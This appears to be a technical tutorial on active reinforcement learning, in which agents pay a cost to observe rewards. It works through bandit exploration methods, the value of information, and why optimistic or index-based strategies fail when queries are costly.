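# Active reinforcement learning: paying to observe rewards, and why optimistic exploration fails

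## Learning from rewards, and why rewards can cost money

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. After each action, the environment returns a number (the reward), and the agent adjusts what it does next. In active reinforcement learning, the agent still earns a reward at every step, but it sees that reward only if it pays a fixed price. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), a paper that goes back to a 2016 workshop, posed the problem in this form, and *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) developed it further. This change matters because the standard exploration methods all assume that the agent sees every reward it earns.

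### The multi-armed bandit

The simplest problem in the field is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler has T rounds to play K machines, called arms, that look alike but pay differently. Slivkins (2019) sets out the rules in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. In each round, the agent picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed probability distribution. It sees this reward but not what the other arms would have given. A news site faces this problem when it picks a headline for each visitor and counts clicks as rewards, as does a doctor who picks one of several treatments for each new patient. If the reward can only be 1 (success) or 0 (failure), the problem is a Bernoulli bandit, and an arm's mean reward is its probability of success.

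Some bandits pay better than others whatever the agent does, so total reward is a poor measure of skill. Researchers use regret instead: the reward an agent would have expected from always playing the best arm, minus the expected reward of the arms it did play. With μ* for the mean of the best arm and μ(aₜ) for the mean of the arm played in round t,

Regret(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

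If the best arm gives an average reward of 0.6 and the agent plays an arm that averages 0.4 for 100 rounds, its regret grows by 20. If an agent never finds the best arm, its regret grows in proportion to T. A good agent's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of each arm's success rate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. In the Bayesian approach, it starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over an arm's success rate θ. After each reward, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. For Bernoulli arms, this update is simple if the prior is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1)·(1−θ)^(β−1). A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. The mean is α/(α+β), and the distribution narrows as α+β grows. Under Beta(1, 1), every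 success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An agent that starts with this prior and sees three successes and one failure has the posterior Beta(4, 2), whose mean is two thirds.

The greedy rule, which is to play whichever arm has the highest estimate, can get stuck on an inferior arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and flat priors on all of them. Suppose the agent begins with the worst arm and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that arm is now 0.75, against 0.5 for the two it has not tried, so it plays the same arm again. As evidence builds up, the estimate settles at 0.7, which is still above 0.5, and the agent may never try the other two. Here exploitation (using what the agent already believes) has prevented exploration (finding out more), and every bandit algorithm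 is an attempt to balance the two.

### Three ways to explore

A second example from Russo and colleagues shows clearly how the standard answers differ. An agent has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 successes on arm 1 and 400 on arm 2. It has tried arm 3 only five times, with two successes. Arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1. Arm 3 looks worse too, but five trials are too few to be sure.

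The epsilon-greedy rule plays the arm with the best estimate most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks an arm at random. This escapes the trap of the greedy rule, but the random trials fall on arm 2 as often as on arm 3, although more trials of arm 2 are practically useless. Slivkins analyzes the regret from such indiscriminate exploration, starting with an even cruder rule for two arms, which plays each arm N times and then commits to the one with the better average. The averages are off by roughly √(log T / N), so the chosen arm may be that much worse than the best one, which can cause a loss of up to about T·√(log T / N) over the remaining rounds. The exploration itself adds a loss of at most N. Setting N near T^(2/3) balances the two losses, and total regret then grows roughly as T^(2/3). Epsilon-greedy achieves the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if ε shrinks over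 time in proportion to t^(−1/3).

Optimism does better. An optimistic agent acts as if each uncertain arm were as good as the evidence allows. The best-known version, UCB1 (the letters stand for upper confidence bound), gives every arm a score and plays the arm with the highest one:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / N),

where t is the current round and N is the number of times the agent has played that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as 1/√N. In the three-arm example, arm 1 scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and arm 2 scores 0.52. Arm 3 scores 0.40 + 1.74 = 2.14, an impossible success rate, but the number only has to rank the arms. So the agent plays arm 3.

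What happens next depends on arm 3's true success rate. If it is 0.4, each trial adds to N and cuts the bonus while the average stays near 0.4, and after about 147 trials in all the score drops below that of arm 1. The agent then goes back to arm 1, having lost about 0.2 successes per round over some 140 rounds, or 28 successes. If the true rate is 0.8, the average climbs, arm 3's score stays the highest even as the bonus shrinks, and the agent has found a better arm that the greedy rule would have missed. The agent needs no separate decision to gather information, because each trial it makes by acting on the optimistic estimate either confirms that estimate or lowers it.

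Slivkins proves this with a short argument. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean, implies that with high probability every arm's average lies within one bonus of its true mean. The best arm then scores at least μ*, and any other arm a scores at most μ(a) plus two bonuses. So the agent prefers arm a only if the gap between μ* and μ(a) is no larger than twice the bonus of a. Since the bonus shrinks with every play, an arm that the agent has played many times cannot be much worse than the best. Regret therefore grows at most as √(K·T·log T), whatever rewards the arms give. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, a large difference even allowing for constants and logarithms. For a fixed set of arms, *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives a stronger result, that the expected regret of UCB1 after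 t rounds is at most a constant plus 8·ln t/Δ for each inferior arm, where Δ is that arm's gap to the best.

Thompson sampling explores at random, choosing each arm with the probability, on the agent's own beliefs, that it is the best. Russo and colleagues trace it to work from 1933 on how to divide patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. In each round the agent draws one success rate at random from its posterior for each arm, and plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm with a wide posterior sometimes produces the highest draw and so gets played, but an arm the agent is confident is bad almost never does. In the example the agent picks arm 1 with probability 0.82, arm 3 with probability 0.18 and arm 2 practically never. Russo and colleagues simulated the bandit with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 ten thousand times, over a thousand rounds each. By the final round Thompson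 sampling picked the best arm in the overwhelming majority of runs, and its regret per round was approaching zero, while the greedy rule's was not.

### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

In most problems, unlike in a bandit, a choice made now affects the options available later. The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the bandit as the special case in which the state never changes.

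Many of these problems are divided into episodes, which are runs of a fixed number of steps. After each episode, the agent returns to a starting state but keeps what it has learned. The horizon is the number of rounds (in a bandit) or episodes (in an MDP) in which the agent can still use what it learns. A discovery is far more valuable when a thousand episodes remain than in the last episode.

Because actions have consequences, the immediate reward can mislead. Imagine a patient who makes two visits to a clinic. On the first visit the doctor can prescribe a drug, which brings a reward of 3 and leaves the patient in a condition where the best treatment on the second visit brings 2. Or the doctor can operate, which brings −1 at once but leads to a condition where the best treatment brings 8. The drug is better on the day, but the operation is better over the episode, by 7 to 5. These totals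 are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then acting in the best possible way:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + the average, over possible next states s′, of the highest Q(s′, a′).

Once an agent has the Q-values, it needs no further planning, since the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

Q-learning estimates these numbers directly from experience, without first building a model of the transitions. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, seeing the reward r and arriving in s′, it moves the entry a fraction η of the way towards what it has just experienced:

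new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η·[r + highest Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)].

For example, if the table's entry for the operation is 5, the reward is −1, and the best entry for the next state is 8, then the target is −1 + 8 = 7. With η = 0.1, the entry rises to 5.2. Many versions also discount later rewards, but this is unnecessary with short episodes. The formula uses the observed reward r at every step.

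A Q-learner still has to explore, and commonly uses the epsilon-greedy rule. Optimism and Thompson sampling can also be used in MDPs. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes optimism in a form that applies to any environment. The agent identifies the environments consistent with the data and acts as if the most favourable were the real one. In an MDP, this usually means adding a bonus to each uncertain reward and planning with the increased rewards. Thompson sampling becomes posterior sampling, or PSRL, in which the agent draws one complete MDP from its beliefs, follows the best policy for that MDP during an episode, then updates its beliefs and draws again.

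### Where the cost comes from

In many applications the reward is free. A chess program can compute whether it has won, and a news site records clicks automatically. Schulze and Evans point out that free rewards are natural when someone has written the whole reward function in advance, but less so when rewards arise one at a time, as the agent acts.

The paper's example is a medical trial of two treatments. Giving the treatments costs little, but each additional patient costs £5,000 because doctors have to assess whether the treatment worked. A bandit algorithm assigns the treatments, and after 200 patients the difference between their average evaluations is tiny. An ordinary bandit algorithm can't take the £5,000 into account when the choice is whether to continue the trial, because its decision to explore depends only on the estimated difference between the treatments.

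Suppose both treatments succeed about 60 per cent of the time and the true difference is two percentage points. To estimate that difference with a standard error of one point, the trial would need to evaluate about 4,800 patients on each treatment, at a total cost of £48 million. Whether better treatment for future patients justifies that cost depends on how many there will be and how much a success is worth. At some point it makes sense to stop paying for evaluations and keep treating patients, even though each treatment will still succeed or fail without being evaluated.

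Krueger and colleagues start from the difficulty of writing down what people want. People judge driving through a busy city or holding a conversation by notions such as safety and enjoyment, which nobody has a ready formula for. Instead, a person can watch the agent and score its actions as they happen. The person then has to judge only the situations that the agent reaches, but the work is still slow and expensive, and keeping someone on call to answer without delay also costs money. High-quality feedback from the users of a web application can be expensive too, and companies that test new products sometimes pay customers for their opinions.

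Schulze and Evans suggest reducing this cost by not producing rewards that the agent can already predict. Similarly, in active learning, a program learning to classify examples chooses which ones a person should label. The goal there is accurate labels, while the goal in active reinforcement learning is to earn as much as possible, so a reward is worth paying for only if seeing it could lead to better choices later.

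## The active reinforcement learning problem

### Definition

An active reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process with one extra number, the price of seeing a reward. Schulze and Evans write it as a tuple:

(S, A, P, R, τ, c).

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P the transition function and R the reward function, which gives a distribution of rewards for each state-action pair. Each episode has length τ, and c > 0 is the query cost, in the same units as reward. At the start, the agent knows S, A, τ and c, but not P or R.

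At each step the agent chooses a pair (i, a). Here a is an ordinary action, and i records whether the agent pays to see the reward of that action: i = 1 is a query, and i = 0 means that it does not look. The environment then produces a reward r and a next state exactly as it would in an ordinary MDP, and the query affects neither. If the agent queried, it sees r and pays c, so the step is worth r − c to it. Otherwise it receives the null reward, a blank symbol written ⊥. The next state is free to see in both cases, but in the version of Krueger and colleagues the agent has to decide about the query before it sees that state. The return adds up all the steps:

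Return = (r₁ − i₁·c) + (r₂ − i₂·c) + (r₃ − i₃·c) + …

This sum includes every reward, even those the agent never observed. Suppose the rewards in three rounds are 1, 0 and 1, the query cost is 0.5, and the agent queries only in the first round. Its return is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, but it observed only 1, ⊥, ⊥, so it can't calculate its return.

Unlike a reward of zero, the null reward ⊥ gives the agent no evidence. An agent whose belief about a Bernoulli arm is Beta(4, 2) moves to Beta(4, 3) when it sees a failure, and its estimate of the success rate falls from 0.67 to 0.57. After ⊥, the belief stays at Beta(4, 2). If the agent treated ⊥ as zero, its estimate for any action it kept taking without observing the reward would soon fall toward zero.

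For bandits, Krueger and colleagues measure performance by a regret that includes the query costs. With μ* for the mean of the best arm, it is the expected value of

Regret(T) = (μ* − r₁ + c·i₁) + (μ* − r₂ + c·i₂) + … + (μ* − r_T + c·i_T).

Regret is measured against an agent that plays the best arm in every round and never queries. Schulze and Evans use a two-armed test bandit with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and a query cost of 0.5. An agent that queries the worse arm once and the better arm twice, then plays the better arm without querying for the remaining rounds, has an expected regret of 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.1, of which 1.5 is the cost of the queries.

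The same bandit shows why an ordinary algorithm can't just query every round. Over 40 rounds, an agent that always plays the better arm and always queries has an expected return of 40 × 0.8 − 40 × 0.5 = 12. An agent that picks an arm by coin toss each round and never queries has an expected return of 20.

### What the definition leaves out

One of Krueger and colleagues' two simplifying assumptions is that a reward arrives immediately after the agent pays for it. But a program that acts many times a second can't wait for a human answer before each action, so it would have to take many more actions before learning whether the first was any good. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a query cost that varies with the situation could reflect the expense of keeping a person on call, but they leave delay itself to future work.

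Some later work drops this assumption. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) considers agents such as a program that repairs software. The program gets an assessment of its patch for free, but only an expensive end-to-end test confirms whether the patch works. The agent can pay for this test only after the episode has ended, so the result can improve later episodes but not the one being tested. During an episode, the agent can also pay for information about hidden events, in time to change its next action.

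The other assumption is that the agent can query only the action it is taking now, not one it took earlier or one it has never tried. To learn an action's reward, it must therefore take that action and accept the result, so the full cost of the information includes any reward it gave up by not doing something better. In a clinical trial, for example, researchers can learn how well a treatment works only by giving it to a patient.

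This restriction makes sense when the human can see things that the agent's description of the state leaves out, because the person then has to judge the real situation. But if the description is complete, the agent can also ask about past or imaginary cases, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a video game example in which an agent asks how many points it got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up, and then asks about a bigger ship. An agent that can ask such questions may need far fewer risky or wasteful actions to learn the same rewards.

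The definition also fixes one price for all queries. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) lets the price depend on the action. Its example is human feedback on an AI system's output, which is cheap for a short factual answer but expensive for a long mathematical derivation or a legal argument. If similar actions tend to have similar rewards, the agent can learn about an expensive action by querying a cheaper one like it. Finally, a query in the original problem always succeeds. In monitored decision processes, a separate process called the monitor determines which rewards the agent sees. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) includes experiments in which a paid request reveals the reward as rarely as one time in twenty.

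### Very cheap and very expensive queries

If c is close to zero, the agent can query at every step and use any ordinary algorithm. At c = 0 the regret above becomes the ordinary bandit regret. If c is very large, the agent should never query and should always choose the action that looks best under its prior beliefs, even if those beliefs are poor.

Whether a query cost is large depends on how much the agent could still gain. In the test bandit, an agent expects 0.5 per round if it doesn't know which arm is which, and 0.8 if it does. Over 40 rounds, complete knowledge is worth at most 40 × 0.3 = 12, so the agent should not query even once if a query costs more than 12. Over 4,000 rounds the limit is 1,200, and a query that costs 12 could easily be worthwhile.

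Between these extremes the agent has to choose which rewards to observe, and the best choice depends on the query cost. Suppose a query costs far more than the difference between the arms, but the horizon is long enough to make some queries worthwhile. Then it hardly matters whether the agent plays a slightly worse arm while querying. It mainly needs to identify a good arm with few queries, since it will play that arm for the rest of the horizon. Krueger and colleagues compare this case to best-arm identification, in which an algorithm is judged only by the arm it finally recommends. At moderate query costs the agent has to both limit its losses while exploring and find a good arm, but a bound they cite shows that an algorithm that loses little while it explores can't also be arbitrarily good at the final choice. Active bandits also belong to partial monitoring, the general theory of online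 decisions in which feedback need not reveal the payoff.

### Origin of the problem

An earlier form of the problem appeared in June 2016 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described semi-supervised reinforcement learning. There, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is judged on all of them. In the active version, the agent chooses which rewards to request. The aim is to use few requests and little training time, but the agent subtracts nothing from its return when it makes a request. One suggested test was an Atari game in which the agent has to take a special action, such as pausing the game, to see its score.

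Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier added a cost for observing rewards, in a paper that covers bandits and small MDPs. They presented it at the Future of Interactive Learning Machines workshop at the 2016 NeurIPS conference and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in November 2020, so later papers cite it under either year. Evans then wrote the 2018 follow-up with Sebastian Schulze, which gave the problem the tuple above and treated it as a planning problem. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) later gave the bandit version its own name in *Bandits with costly reward observations*. That paper's motivating example is content moderation, where reliable labels are expensive. Schur and colleagues also use the name and credit all three papers.

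The name "active reinforcement learning" is older than the problem. Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong (2008) used it for a method that starts from an expert's possibly inaccurate model of an MDP. The method estimates how much each transition probability or reward would have to change for a different policy to become optimal, then explores where the smallest change would be enough. For example, a surveillance helicopter should avoid flying close to the ground whether the probability of a crash is 0.9 or 0.95, so the exact figure matters little, but the chance of a good photograph from a given angle matters a great deal. As in the later problem, information has value only if it could change the policy, but Epshteyn and colleagues did not charge the agent for observing rewards.

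### Sparse rewards

Rewards are sparse if almost all of them are zero. Frozen Lake, a standard test environment, is a grid of 64 squares in which the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else. Some squares are holes in the ice, and stepping into one ends the episode, as does reaching the goal. An ordinary agent that visits thirty squares without reaching the goal sees thirty zeros, and learns from each one that the square is not the goal.

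In active reinforcement learning, the agent must pay a query cost to see a reward. If it never queries, it sees no reward on any of the thirty steps, and when the episode ends, it can't tell whether it reached the goal or fell through the ice. Free queries would show it the zeros, but rewards would still be sparse, so the goal would be as hard to find as in the ordinary game. The query cost adds a second difficulty, since the agent must also pay to recognize success when it happens.

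### Paying to see the state

*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) studies the reverse problem, in which the agent always receives the reward but pays to see the next state. As in active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses both an action and whether to measure. If it doesn't pay, it estimates its state from a model built on earlier measurements. In the paper's version of Frozen Lake, each measurement of the agent's position costs 0.01.

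Suppose the agent already knows the whole map and the reward in every square. In active reinforcement learning, it has no further reason to query. An agent that pays to see its position can also stop looking if each move takes it where it intends, because it can keep track by counting moves. But Frozen Lake also has a slippery setting, in which a move may take the agent somewhere else, so even an agent with perfect knowledge of the map may need to keep looking. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) state more generally that the probability of measuring a hidden reward falls to zero as the estimate of its mean improves, while the need to measure a hidden state may never go away, because chance keeps changing the state.

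Gao and colleagues study a problem in which gathering observations can make future states worse. They consider an app that encourages physical activity and can survey its users about their commitment to being active. Nothing is deducted from the agent's reward for a survey, but frequent surveys tire people and may make the app's later messages less effective. The agent may also be unable to see its rewards, since these depend on the hidden state.

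*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) describes another variant, in which each action has its own probability of revealing the state that follows. When the agent sees the state, it also learns the total reward since its last observation. If it has taken five actions since then and the total is 3, it doesn't know how much each one earned. In active reinforcement learning, by contrast, a query gives the reward of one known action.

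### Learning an accurate reward function

Some techniques from active learning carry over to active reinforcement learning. If the rewards of different actions are related, for instance, an agent can query the one that gives the most information about the others. But an active learner aims for accuracy, so it can pay to observe rewards that don't help an agent achieve a high return.

Schulze and Evans illustrate this with Late Fork, a corridor with a choice at its end. The smallest version has three states, with one action in each of the first two and two actions in the third. The agent knows where every action leads but doesn't know any of the four rewards. An active learner has reason to query all four. But every policy takes the first two actions, so their rewards can't affect which policy is best. An agent that wants a high return should query only the two actions at the fork. In Early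 Fork, where the choice comes at the beginning, the rewards further along help determine which branch is better, so all of them are relevant.

### A fixed number of labels

A label budget limits the number of observed rewards instead of charging for each one. For example, a project may have money for exactly 500 human judgments and no way to use what is left over. A label budget is also a natural way to describe reward selection under limited feedback, the subject of *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025).

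In the last round of a bandit, an observation comes too late to help. An agent with one label left in its budget still loses nothing by using it, whereas an agent that pays c per query loses c. A budget limits the number of queries but gives the agent no reason to stop before reaching the limit. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) criticizes an earlier algorithm by Efroni and colleagues on this ground. That algorithm obeys a hard limit that grows over time, but it uses up the whole allowance even when the best arm is easy to identify. If each query had a price, skipping the unnecessary labels would have increased the agent's return.

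## What one observed reward is worth

Paying to see a reward makes sense only if the agent might act differently afterwards. In decision theory, the benefit is called the expected value of sample information. It is the return an agent can expect if it sees an observation before deciding, minus the return it can expect if it decides without one. Krueger and colleagues use this as the standard for active reinforcement learning, where an optimal agent queries when the value is greater than the query cost c.

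The agent has to calculate this value before it sees the reward. For each reward it might see, it updates its beliefs and works out the return it could then expect. It averages these returns, weighting each by the probability of that reward under its current beliefs, and subtracts the return it would expect without looking. The result is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it has seen. It is zero if the agent would act the same way whatever it saw.

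The expected value of perfect information is usually easier to calculate. It compares the agent's expected reward now with its expected reward if it knew every success rate exactly. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes it as an upper bound on the value of any new information. This bound ruled out any query costing more than 12 in the 40-round test bandit. But a query buys only one noisy reward, so it can be worth less than its cost c even when perfect information is worth far more than c.

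### One uncertain arm

A bandit has two arms and runs for n rounds. Arm A gives a reward of 0.5 in every round, and the agent knows this. Arm B gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent's belief about arm B's success rate is Beta(1, 1), so its estimate of that rate is 0.5. If the agent never queries, it expects 0.5 per round whichever arm it plays.

Suppose instead that it plays B in the first round, pays to see the reward, and then plays whichever arm looks better for the rest of the horizon. The first round costs it nothing but c, since B pays as much on average as A. Two things can happen:

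- With probability 1/2 it sees a success. Its belief about B becomes Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3, so it plays B from then on.
- With probability 1/2 it sees a failure. Its belief becomes Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3, so it plays A from then on and earns 0.5 per round.

The expected reward in each later round is

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12,

which is 1/12 more than before. There are n − 1 later rounds, so the query pays for itself when

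(n − 1)/12 > c.

At a query cost of 0.5, the agent needs at least eight rounds for one observed reward to be worth more than it costs. With 100 rounds, the same observation is worth 99/12 = 8.25, more than sixteen times the query cost.

Knowing B's success rate exactly would be worth somewhat more. The agent would play A whenever the rate was below 0.5, which happens half the time, and B otherwise. When B's rate is above 0.5, it averages 0.75, so the agent would expect 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.75 = 0.625 per round. This is a gain of 1/8 per round, or 12.5 over 100 rounds. A single observation provides two thirds of that gain.

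### When one observation changes nothing

Now suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.7. The belief about B is still Beta(1, 1), the horizon is 100 rounds, and a query costs 0.5. A success would raise the agent's estimate for B to 2/3, and a failure would lower it to 1/3. Both are below 0.7, so the agent would go back to A either way, and the query has zero value in a calculation that looks only one observation ahead. The observation also costs more than before. B gives 0.5 on average, so the agent loses 0.2 of reward by playing it, which brings the total cost to 0.7.

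The agent can also make a second observation. Suppose it queries B once, then returns to A for good if it sees a failure or queries B again if it sees a success. After a first success, the probability of another is 2/3. Two successes give the belief Beta(3, 1), with a mean of 3/4, and the agent then plays B for the remaining 98 rounds without querying. A success followed by a failure gives Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 1/2, and the agent returns to A.

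The gain comes entirely from the case of two successes, which has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. In that case, the agent earns 0.75 instead of 0.7 in each of 98 rounds:

expected gain = 1/3 × 98 × 0.05 = 1.633.

The first query costs 0.2 in lost reward and 0.5 in query cost. The second takes place only after a success, so with probability 1/2. By then B pays 2/3 on average, and the lost reward is only 0.7 − 0.667 = 0.033:

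expected cost = 0.7 + 1/2 × (0.033 + 0.5) = 0.967.

The plan therefore gains 1.633 − 0.967, or about 0.67, compared with always playing A. It does better than always playing A when there are at least 61 rounds. Adding a third query after two successes improves the plan, because B could still be worse than it looks. A failure would lower the estimate to 0.6 and send the agent back to A, while a success would raise it to 0.8. The expected reward per round over the last 97 rounds rises from 0.75 to 0.775, a total gain of 2.425 for a query cost of 0.5. Making this query whenever the first two show successes raises the plan's net gain from 0.67 to 1.31.

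The next table shows how much the agent's expected reward per later round, excluding costs, rises if it sees a fixed number of rewards from B before choosing an arm.

| Rewards seen from B | A pays 0.5 | A pays 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.114 | 0.036 |
| Perfect information | 0.125 | 0.045 |

When A yields 0.7, the second observation is worth more than the first. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the discovery that information need not have diminishing returns to Radner and Stiglitz in 1984. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, conclude from it that with many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some completely than to test them all equally. Similarly, if the example had two unknown arms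 like B and the agent could make two observations, observing each arm once would be worth nothing, while observing one arm twice would be worth 0.017 per round.

The one-step calculation fails even more often once the agent has collected some data. Suppose it has seen 50 successes in 100 trials of one arm and 40 in 100 trials of another. One more reward can't reverse the order of the two estimates, so the one-step value of a query is zero. Yet with flat priors, the second arm still has about an 8 per cent chance of being the better one. Krueger and colleagues say this is why a greedy agent, which values each query by itself, stops querying too early.

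In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) studied a program that must choose one action, such as a move in a game, and can first simulate what each action might lead to, at a fixed cost per simulation. They proved that the one-step rule may stop simulating before the optimal policy would, but never continues when the optimal policy would stop. In their experiment with 25 possible actions, the one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, and reducing the cost of simulations further no longer improved its results.

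### Query first, then stop

So far we have compared querying now with never querying. Krueger and colleagues explain why waiting to query later can't help in a bandit. If the agent doesn't query, it receives ⊥ and its beliefs stay the same. In the next round it faces the same decision with one round fewer in which to use the answer, so the value of information can only have gone down. An optimal agent therefore queries every round from the start until it stops for good.

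In the first example, with A paying 0.5, delaying a query by one round lowers its value by 1/12. A query in round 1 of 20 is worth 19/12 − 0.5 = 1.08 after its cost, and the same query in round 5 is worth 15/12 − 0.5 = 0.75. Moving queries earlier also helps in plans with several of them. If a plan has queries in rounds 1, 2 and 10, the agent can move the third query to round 3. For the same price, it gets the same kind of evidence and has seven more rounds to act on it. In 2026, Schur and colleagues proved a general theorem based on this kind of reordering.

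The agent doesn't have to fix the number of queries in advance. In the second example, it stops querying after the first reward if that reward is a failure and continues if it is a success. The argument depends on success rates staying the same. If they drifted, old observations would become unreliable, and the agent might have good reason to resume querying.

Unlike in an ordinary bandit, the agent here learns from playing an arm only if it queries the reward. If A gives 0.7, playing B without a query loses 0.2 on average and teaches the agent nothing. As Krueger and colleagues point out, an agent should therefore play an arm it believes is worse only if it also queries the reward.

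### Why no score for each arm can be optimal

Many bandit algorithms give each arm a number and play the arm with the highest one. If the number depends only on what the agent knows about that arm, researchers call it an index. For ordinary bandits with independent arms and discounted rewards, the Gittins index gives the optimal policy. This simplifies the problem, because the agent can analyze each arm separately. Krueger and colleagues argue that no index gives the optimal policy for active bandits, citing a counterexample from Hay and colleagues.

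In the counterexample, the agent eventually takes one of three options. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. Option 3 has a known value. Before choosing, the agent can find out exactly what option 1 or option 2 is worth, for 0.2 each. Hay and colleagues solved the problem for a range of values of option 3.

Let option 3 be worth 0. Without looking, the agent would take option 2, which is worth 1 on average. If it looks at option 1 first, it finds either 1.5 and takes it, or −1.5 and takes option 2 instead. This gives an average of (1.5 + 1)/2 − 0.2 = 1.05. If it looks at option 2 first, it finds either 1.75 and takes it, or 0.25, in which case it does best to pay another 0.2 to look at option 1. It then gets either 1.5 or 0.25, an average of 0.675 after the second payment. Looking at option 2 first therefore gives (1.75 +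 0.675)/2 − 0.2 = 1.0125, so the agent should start with option 1.

If option 3 is worth 1, the agent has a good alternative when option 2 turns out to be poor. Looking at option 2 first is now the better choice by the same calculation.

| Value of option 3 | No looking | Option 1 first | Option 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.0125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1375 | 1.2 |

Options 1 and 2 don't change between the two rows. An index would therefore give each option the same number in both rows and rank them the same way, but the best order is reversed.

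Hay and colleagues' agent makes only one final choice, while a bandit agent earns a reward in every round. This makes little difference if the horizon is long. Suppose each arm pays its fixed but unknown amount in each of 1,000 rounds, and a query costs 200. Every figure in the table is then about a thousand times larger, and the better order comes out ahead by 37.5 in the first row and 62.5 in the second. The agent gains or loses at most a few points while querying, so the reversal remains. The Gittins index also fails in a related problem from *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026), where the agent has a fixed number of trials and then makes a single choice.

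### The exact solution and its size

Since the agent has to consider all the arms and all the later queries together, the exact answer requires dynamic programming, a method that solves the last round first and works backwards. Write b for the agent's beliefs, m for the number of rounds left, and μ(a) for its current estimate of arm a. Because the agent never starts querying again after it stops, it has two kinds of choice in each situation:

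- Stop, and play the arm with the highest estimate for all m rounds. This is worth m × the highest μ(a).
- Query some arm a. This is worth μ(a) − c + μ(a) × V(b after a success, m − 1) + (1 − μ(a)) × V(b after a failure, m − 1).

V(b, m) is the value of the best of these choices, and it is zero when no rounds are left. This calculation counts the full value of a query, including the value of any later queries it makes worthwhile.

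In a Bernoulli bandit, the agent's belief about each arm depends on two counts, its observed successes and failures. With K arms there are 2K counts, each of which can be as high as n, so the number of situations grows on the order of n^(2K). With one uncertain arm and 100 rounds, as in the examples, this is about 10,000, which a computer can handle immediately. With two uncertain arms it is 100 million. One of Krueger and colleagues' test problems has six arms and 10,000 rounds, for which the formula gives 10^48. The growth is polynomial for a fixed number of arms, but Krueger and colleagues call the method "completely prohibitive in practice" and instead use algorithms that estimate the value of a query. In Guha's budgeted problem, dynamic programming over all the arms together also takes exponential time in general.

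However, some limits on the number of queries are easy to calculate. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of observations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one observation. The same bound holds for an active bandit, because an agent that spent more on queries, on average, than perfect information is worth would do better never to query. With A paying 0.7, perfect information is worth 0.045 per round, or 4.5 over 100 rounds, so at a query cost of 0.5 the agent should make at most nine queries on average.

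It can occasionally make more, if the evidence stays close to the borderline. For a known arm that pays λ, Hay and colleagues' analysis shows that one more reward, after N earlier ones, raises the expected reward per later round by at most

λ(1 − λ)/(N + 3).

With λ = 0.5 and N = 0, this is 1/12, as in the first example. With λ = 0.7 and 28 rewards already seen, it is 0.21/31, or about 0.0068. A query in round 29 would leave 71 rounds to use the answer, so it would be worth at most 0.48, less than its price. Later queries would be worth even less, so the agent should never make more than 28 queries.

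### Rewards that cannot affect the choice

In a Markov decision process, the agent also has to decide which of the many rewards along its path are worth seeing. The expected return of a policy in one episode, leaving query costs aside, is the sum over all states and actions of

(expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s) × R(s, a).

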